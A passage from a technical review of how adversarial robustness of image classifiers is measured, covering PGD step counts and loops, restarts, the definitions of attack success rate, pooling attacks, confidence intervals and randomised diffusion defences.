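A tester who can't run long attacks on every encoder can use ρ to choose which ones to test. If only 11 of the 42 encoders could have a 200-step test, choosing those with the highest ρ would find 11 of the 17 large drops. Choosing those with the highest survival rates would find five, and choosing at random would find four or five.

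The result is partly unsurprising, since ρ measures what PGD gained after its first step and the later drop measures what it gained after its tenth. The slope of the success curve over the first ten steps might work just as well, but Huang and colleagues don't compare ρ with it. A low ρ also doesn't mean that an encoder is robust. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder Swin-B with two methods. The first lowered its median ρ by 1.015 and the second by 0.541. But survival after 50 steps rose by only 7.5 points with the first, compared with 25.7 with the second, because the first method also reduced λ.

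The budgets were very small. The max-norm budget was 0.375/255, which is less than half a pixel level and under a tenth of RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. At 1/255, the correlation fell to +0.388, because the median encoder's survival was only 6% after ten steps and could not fall much further. None of the 42 encoders was trained for robustness. Four robust encoders, tested separately, lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, but their leads were too large for such a small L2 budget to be a hard test. The study is good evidence that ten steps can mislead on ordinary networks, but whether ρ would identify the weak defences at 8/255 remains untested.

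### When PGD repeats itself

Ordinary networks fail much faster at the usual budgets. The undefended ResNet-50 mentioned earlier took a median of three steps. Doldo and colleagues also tested 12 defended networks from RobustBench with up to 1,000 steps per picture. Many more pictures survived on these networks, but among those that PGD flipped, the median was still two or three steps on every network.

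Nearly all the computation therefore goes to survivors. On ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet network, PGD took 29.1 million steps, of which only about 35,000 were on pictures that it flipped. Stopping at the first wrong label saves little computation on such a network, so the tester needs a way to stop early on survivors.

This is possible because of the loops described earlier, in which PGD returns to a picture it has already visited. With a clean start and a fixed step size of ε/4, a colour value can take only nine positions between −ε and +ε, ignoring the limits of the pixel scale. If the loss is highest between two adjacent positions, PGD moves the value up from the lower one and down from the upper one, so it alternates between them. At the edge of the region, projection can have the same effect by returning a value to the position it has just left. The whole picture repeats if every value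 is either alternating like this or stuck at its limit.

The classifier has already labelled every picture in the loop correctly, so stopping the attack there gives the same result as running all 1,000 steps. This holds only if the classifier makes no random choices, since these could break the loop.

Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical code for each change to the picture and stop the attack when a code repeats. On all 12 networks, the robust accuracy matched that of full PGD to the last reported digit, though the savings from stopping early varied widely.

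| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy | Steps, full PGD | Steps, stopping at loops | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 90.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 4.8 million | 0.2 million | 96.2% |
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 44.93% | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 1.7% |
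| R18_ddpm | CIFAR-10 | 59.61% | 6.0 million | 0.2 million | 96.4% |

Running time fell by similar proportions, and on the two networks with almost no loops, the extra check slowed the attack by at most 2%. The method saves less when the step limit is low because loops can start late. One CIFAR-10 picture entered a two-step loop only after 845 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the method still saved 20% to 60% on several networks.

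Another remedy is to prevent the loops. *WITCHcraft* (2019) keeps PGD moving by choosing step sizes at random. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over ordinary PGD grew with the number of steps, as we would expect if ordinary PGD was wasting its later steps.

### More steps or more restarts

A tester with a fixed amount of computing time can do longer runs or more of them. Mosbach and colleagues' results show what each can add. They tested adversarial logit pairing and two defences by Kannan and colleagues that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises a network for giving two random ordinary pictures different scores, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 pictures.

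| Defence and dataset | Short run | Longer run with larger steps | The longer run, many restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the short run used 40 steps, the longer one used 200, and the results in the last column came from 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, at 16/255, the figures were 10 steps, 400 steps and 100 restarts. The longer runs also used larger steps, so the middle column doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

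Restarts mattered most on MNIST, including for adversarial training, where they lowered accuracy by more than the longer run had. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on single MNIST pictures. For some pictures, only a few starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. If one run succeeds with probability p, then r independent runs succeed at least once with probability:

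1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If each restart has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier on a given input, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten restarts and 63% with 100. A tester who tries ten restarts and sees almost no gain could still be missing many such inputs. This may be what happened with the network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, where 1,000 restarts lowered accuracy much more than extra steps did.

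On recent defences, a moderate number of restarts adds little. Doldo and colleagues gave PGD 500 steps per image on seven CIFAR networks and restarted it from a new random point whenever it entered a loop. Compared with stopping at the loop, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and on some networks it took more than ten times as many steps.

Too many restarts can also leave each run too short. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new attack, compared it with Auto-PGD and others at equal total numbers of steps. Auto-PGD did badly at 20 steps and levelled off only after 500. The comparison divided each total among five restarts, or ten when the total was above 100, so each run had only four steps when the total was 20. Part of Auto-PGD's poor result must come from this split.

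In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) suggest tuning the step size, the loss and the update rule with a single run, then using the remaining computing time for restarts. They present this as a rule of thumb, since the best split between steps and restarts isn't known. It is clearly right for a defence on which the attack soon starts to loop, because further steps after that point are useless.

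### What a flat curve can hide

If the success rate is still rising at the last step, running the attack for more steps would find more failures. A plateau shows only that this attack, with these settings, has stopped finding them, and a different attack or different settings might still find more.

Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input value and three classes. Raising the value within the budget brings one wrong class's score closer to the true class's, but never above it. Lowering the value makes the classifier choose the other wrong class. PGD moves in whichever direction increases the loss from its random start, so half of the runs end at the upper limit, where the label is still correct and a thousand more steps would not change it. Two random starts succeed 75% of the time, while two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed.

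This classifier is linear, so the trap can occur without a complicated loss surface. In a million random linear examples with three classes, two ordinary PGD runs found 96.2% of the possible misclassifications. They found 92.4% when only one wrong class could win, which Gowal and colleagues expect to be typical of good classifiers.

The loss can also cause an early plateau. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks (2022)* ran PGD for 100 steps without restarts and found that switching from cross-entropy to a margin-based loss during the run always flipped more inputs than using either loss throughout. The rounding problem described earlier can make the curve flat from the start. Croce and Hein made PGD work on one such network by dividing the scores by a constant, and rescaling rather than adding steps also exposed GAIRAT's weakness.

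Two attacks can even level off at very different accuracies on the same network. In Doldo and colleagues' comparison, five of seven CIFAR networks kept higher accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss than under plain PGD, by as much as 11 points. Both attacks had 500 steps per picture, though Auto-PGD divided its steps between five starts. Croce and Hein had found Auto-PGD stronger on most networks, so a tester shouldn't assume that either attack will level off at the lower accuracy.

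### A stopping rule

Carlini and colleagues' basic test is to double the number of steps and check that the success rate doesn't rise. A fuller version, which also covers restarts and the choice of loss, could go like this:

1. Check that the steps can cover the budget. The number of steps times the step size should be at least ε from a clean start and 2ε from a random one, and preferably several times that. Rajhans and Khawarev's weakest attacks would have failed this check.
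2. Run 100 steps on every clean-correct input, and count an input as flipped from its first wrong label.
3. Double the limit for the survivors. Repeat until two doublings in a row each add less than half a percentage point to the success rate.
4. Run the attack from ten random starts, and double that number until the same condition holds.
5. Try a margin-based loss, runs aimed at each wrong class, and a different step size. If any of these adds half a point or more, return to step 3 with the stronger attack.

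The half-point threshold is convenient but not established. Ranking two defences that are half a point apart requires a much smaller threshold and enough test inputs to measure differences that small.

Doubling the step limit takes less compute than it might seem. Inputs that have already failed need no more steps, and plain PGD can continue from the last image rather than restart. Auto-PGD does need a new run, because its step sizes depend on the limit. Stopping a run once it starts to loop saves more compute. On ConvNeXt-L, PGD ran for a median of 82 steps on each surviving input before it detected a loop, so raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 would add little compute for most of them.

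If computing time runs out before the success rate levels off, the tester can publish the rates at the last two step counts. For ViT-B/16, these would be 91.6% at 200 steps and 94.1% at 500, so a reader could see that the rate was still rising.

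## Which inputs and runs the success rate should count

Once an attack has converged, the tester still has to turn thousands of individual results into one number. In the earlier ten-input example, the classifier mislabelled one input before the attack, the attack flipped seven, and two survived. Those results give three different rates:

| Inputs counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the attack flipped | Clean-correct inputs | 7/9 (78%) |
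| Inputs the attack flipped | All inputs | 7/10 (70%) |
| All inputs with a wrong label under attack | All inputs | 8/10 (80%) |

The rates are close because the classifier made only one mistake of its own. They move further apart as clean accuracy falls.

### Dividing by all inputs or by clean-correct ones

Two CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier rank differently by attack success rate depending on the denominator. One was trained in a way that made robustness proofs possible, and the other is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Both results come from AutoAttack at 8/255.

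| Network | Clean accuracy | Wrong under attack, share of all inputs | Flipped, share of clean-correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for proofs | 44.7% | 67.4% | 27.0% |
| Adversarially trained | about 87% | 56.0% | about 50% |

The network trained for proofs labels fewer pictures correctly than the other network, with or without an attack, even though its attack success rate is far lower. Its rate is low partly because it gets only its easiest pictures right, and those labels are probably the hardest for an attack to change. In the extreme case, a classifier that calls every picture a cat has an attack success rate of zero.

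The success rate over correctly classified clean inputs is a good way to compare attacks on one network, because the denominator stays the same. Robust accuracy is safer for comparing defences, and reporting clean accuracy next to it lets readers work out the success rate.

Carlini and colleagues note that some papers also use a different numerator, counting an altered input as adversarial whenever the classifier gives it a different label than it gave the original. Under that rule, the mislabelled input in the ten-input example would count as a success if the attack changed its label, even to the correct one.

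### Targeted attacks and the choice of step

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, so its success rate is usually lower than that of an untargeted attack. Suppose an attack within the budget can make a ten-class classifier label a picture of a cat as "dog" but not as any of the other eight wrong classes. An attack that targets one wrong class at random has a one-in-nine chance of success. If the tester runs the attack against all nine wrong classes, only one run in nine succeeds, but the picture is still vulnerable.

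A targeted run can miss its target class and still cause an error. When Engstrom and colleagues attacked the logit-pairing network with random targets, 0.8% of images got a wrong label other than the target. A tester who wants to know how often the classifier can be wrong should count these errors too.

Targeted runs can still find failures that untargeted ones miss, as in the three-class example from Gowal and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both, because many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the right class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a particular wrong one.

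The success rate also depends on which step is checked. In the ten-input example, the silent success bug described earlier would lower the rate from 78% to 67% if the input that failed at step 9 was classified correctly again by step 20. Keeping the picture with the highest loss doesn't fully solve this. With ten classes, the classifier can mislabel one picture at a loss of 0.8 and correctly label a later one at a loss of 1.5. For a classifier without randomness, counting each input as a success from its first wrong label avoids both problems.

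### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on two defences, using the same ten clean-correct inputs each time:

| Defence | Attack 1 flips | Attack 2 flips | Average rate | Best single attack | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inputs 1 to 5 | Inputs 6 to 9 | 45% | 50% | 90% |
| B | Inputs 1 to 6 | Inputs 1 to 6 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Defence A looks better by the average and by the best single attack. But an attacker who can run both attacks flips nine of its ten inputs, compared with six for defence B. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend pooling the attacks, which they write as:

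robust accuracy = mean over x of ( min over a of f(a(x)) )

Here a(x) is the input that attack a produces from x, and f is 1 if the classifier labels a(x) correctly and 0 otherwise. This gives 10% for A and 40% for B. Carlini and colleagues add that the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result, so a gap as wide as A's should be unusual.

Ling and colleagues instead averaged results across attacks in DEEPSEC, their 2019 platform for comparing many attacks and defences through a common interface. They made adversarial images on an undefended network, replayed them against each defence, and highlighted the defence with the highest "average security" over all the attacks. They described the test as non-adaptive, meaning that they didn't adjust the attacks to the defence. Such an average could be useful to someone who expects a mix of ready-made attacks from people who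 know nothing about the defence.

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that DEEPSEC averages over attacks, whereas security depends on the worst case. A DEEPSEC score of 60% means that an attacker fails 60% of the time when picking a norm at random (the max norm half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%) and then a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. A weak form of adversarial training had the highest average on CIFAR-10, although direct attacks had shown it to be less accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues under every norm.

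DEEPSEC also compared attacks on different sets of inputs. LLC is an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ILLC takes many such steps. Against PGD adversarial training, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC, which made the single-step attack look stronger. But it tested the defended network only on pictures that had already fooled the undefended one. LLC had produced 134 of those from 1,000 attempts, and ILLC had produced 1,000. The percentages correspond to about 52 successes for LLC and 163 for ILLC.

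Carlini accepted that DEEPSEC's tables give some information about how well attacks transfer from an undefended network to a defended one. They don't seem to show more than that. An average over replayed attacks can describe results on a particular mix of traffic, but it can't rank defences against someone who chooses the attack.

### Averaging steps to failure

Averaging step counts causes a different problem, because the mean depends on how the inputs that survived the attack are treated. In the ten-input example, the mean was 3.4 steps over the successes alone and 7.1 with each survivor counted as 20 steps.

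The mean number of steps to failure over successful attacks can fall when a defence improves. Suppose a change to the classifier stops the attack from flipping the two inputs that had failed at steps 5 and 9, and nothing else changes. The remaining failures come at steps 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the mean drops from 3.4 to 2.0, although the attack now flips five inputs instead of seven.

Recording survivors as 20 steps avoids this reversal, since the mean rises from 7.1 to 10. Statisticians call this figure a restricted mean. It is the average number of steps an input lasts, up to a limit of 20, and readers can compare it between defences if the limit and all other attack settings are the same. It is misleading only when a paper presents it as the average time to failure.

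The median stays at 3 in this example, so it does not reflect the improvement. A survival curve does, because it now levels off at 4/9 instead of 2/9. For most papers, the curve is the best choice, with the median, if it exists, as a short summary.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A success rate also depends on which inputs happened to be in the test. If p is the measured rate and n the number of inputs in the denominator, the approximate 95% interval is:

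p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is nearly ±10 points for 100 inputs, ±3.1 for 1,000 and ±1.0 for 10,000. The normal approximation behind these figures fails near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of almost no width. If an attack flips none of 1,000 inputs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of inputs. The attack may also have missed adversarial examples, which can cause a much larger error.

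A success rate from a single run also doesn't show how much the rate varies between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Drawing a new set of 1,000 inputs for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. With that much variation, two runs could easily differ by 15 points by chance, but DEEPSEC reported no error bars.

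Two defences tested on the same inputs need a different calculation. Suppose defence A keeps 520 of 1,000 inputs correct under attack and defence B keeps 490. If the tests had used separate inputs, the 95% interval for the difference would be 3.0 ± 4.4 points, so the tester couldn't say which was better. Because the inputs are the same, the tester can see where the defences disagree:

| | B correct | B wrong |
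|---|---|---|
| A correct | 480 | 40 |
| A wrong | 10 | 470 |

The 950 inputs on which the defences agree tell us nothing about which is better. Of the other 50, A wins 40 and B wins 10. With b = 40 and c = 10, the standard error of the difference is:

√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

This comes to 0.7 points, so the interval is 3.0 ± 1.4 and A is clearly ahead. The interval is narrower when the defences agree more often. If A had won 240 inputs and B 210, the difference would still be 3.0 points, but the interval would be ±4.2.

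The same calculation applies to the top two CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%. If each were tested on a separate sample of 10,000 pictures, the interval for the difference would be about ±1.2 points, twice the gap between them. A paired comparison would separate them only if they disagreed on fewer than about 970 pictures, which can't be checked from the two percentages alone.

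Paired comparisons are simplest with robust accuracy, because both defences have the same denominator. To compare success rates, the tester can use only the inputs that both defences label correctly before the attack.

### Randomised defences

Some defences make random choices each time they classify a picture, so the same picture can get different labels. A single wrong label may therefore be due to chance.

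Suppose a randomised defence mislabels an unaltered picture 5% of the time. A useless attack that returns the picture unchanged at every step would have a 64% chance of producing at least one wrong label in 20 steps, and a 99% chance in 100 steps. Counting the first wrong label, which is right for other classifiers, would record this as a success. To avoid that, the tester should save the altered picture and classify it again with fresh randomness.

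The attack also has to account for the randomness, usually by averaging the gradient over many runs before each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing the attack with the random choices fixed. If it still fails, the cause is not the randomness but probably a fault in the attack.

Diffusion purification is a widely studied defence of this kind. It adds noise to a picture, uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) to clean it over many steps, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to its creators. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of 45.83% and notes that researchers still disagree about how evaluations should treat randomness.

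One difficulty is that backpropagation normally stores every cleaning step in memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, kept only the intermediate pictures and their noise, and recomputed each step when the gradient calculation reached it. This roughly doubles the running time but gives the exact gradient. They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, which took about 2,000 gradients per picture. They then classified the saved pictures in two ways. The success rates here are calculated from their accuracies.

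| Cleaning runs per prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.00% | 45.69% | 48.7% |
| 50, with the results combined | 93.33% | 42.75% | 54.2% |

Both rows use the same attack and the same altered pictures. Combining 50 runs makes the more common outcome for each picture nearly certain. This raises clean accuracy, because most unaltered pictures get the right label in most runs, but lowers robust accuracy, because many attacked pictures get a wrong label in most runs. Against a weaker attack that used approximate gradients, combining runs instead raised robust accuracy from 80.39% to 86.08%.

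Du and colleagues also reclassified pictures made with DiffAttack, an earlier attack on the same defence. The DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% robust accuracy, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% with 50 cleaning runs. They warn that stopping at the first wrong label can overstate an attack's success in this way. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the two evaluations also differ in clean accuracy (87.50% and 93.33%).

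More cleaning runs per prediction make the result more repeatable. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run per prediction, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. But more runs don't remove the error that comes from a small test set. With 60 pictures, the sampling interval is still about ±12.5 points, and the average of these trials was about 15 points higher than the result for the same kind of attack on all 510 pictures.

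*Keep It Real* (2025) reports an even lower figure, a worst-case estimate of 14.1% robust accuracy, for a weaker diffusion defence with only nine cleaning steps. That is nine of the 64 pictures tested, all of which were classified correctly before the attack of 100 PGD steps. The paper also notes that the defence's randomness alone can cause errors on pictures it otherwise labels correctly. If the estimate counts such errors, it is too low for a measure meant to count only reliable failures.

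Whether to count a picture that fools the classifier only on some runs depends on how many times the attacker can submit it. An attacker with one attempt needs a picture that works reliably, but one who can resubmit the same picture needs it to work only once. A picture that fools the classifier 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester can report the success rate both for one attempt and for a stated number of attempts.

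*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) applies several of these rules in a test of AI agents that read web-shop pages. For each page, it takes the worst result over several attacks and scores the altered page with fresh noise. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence cut robust accuracy under JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%. The test used only 60 pages, so the 95% intervals were wide (28.3% to 51.7% and 1.7% to 16.7%), but they don't overlap.

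### Other quantities called attack success rate

Some papers use the term for something that isn't a share of inputs at all. In the RAID benchmark of Eddoubi and colleagues, the basic measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector of AI-generated images gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. They define attack success rate as the relative fall in that number:

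ASR = 100 · (AUROC before − AUROC after) / AUROC before

If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.5, no better than guessing, the attack success rate is only 49.5%. A rate of 100% means the detector ranks every real image above every generated one. The rate can also be negative, as in one test where an attack built on one detector slightly improved another (−4.5%). Random noise of the same maximum size had a rate of 9.8% to 15.9%, so even a low positive rate needs to be compared with the rate for noise.

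Eddoubi and colleagues chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the score at which a detector calls an image generated, and they hadn't calibrated that threshold for their data. But the measure can't be converted into a fraction of flipped inputs. Suppose a detector gives every generated image 0.9 and every real one 0.1, and an attack lowers all the generated images to 0.4. Every generated image still scores higher than every real one, so the RAID rate is zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector now labels every generated image real.

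### What a report should state

Naming the attack isn't enough for someone else to reproduce its success rate. DEEPSEC reported 30.4% for FGSM on an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, and Carlini's own version of FGSM reached 66% on the same network. A report should therefore give:

- the test inputs, how the tester chose them, and the number that were clean-correct, flipped and still correct at the end;
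- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale;
- whether the attack was targeted, how the tester chose the targets, and whether other wrong labels counted;
- the loss, step size, number of steps, starting points, restarts and any momentum, with the code and its version;
- whether success means a wrong label at any step, at the highest loss or at the last step;
- how the tester combined several attacks;
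- for step counts, the number given to the first step and the treatment of survivors;
- for a randomised defence, the number of runs averaged for each gradient, the number combined for each prediction, and the number of attempts allowed;
- the sampling interval, and the variation between repeated runs if the attack or the defence is random.

Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release their code and the exact network they tested. It would also be useful to release a file with one row per input, giving the true label, the label before the attack, and the first failing step under each attack. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the file would have 10,000 short rows. Another researcher could then change the denominator, add the results of a newer attack, or make a paired comparison with a different defence without rerunning the old attacks.
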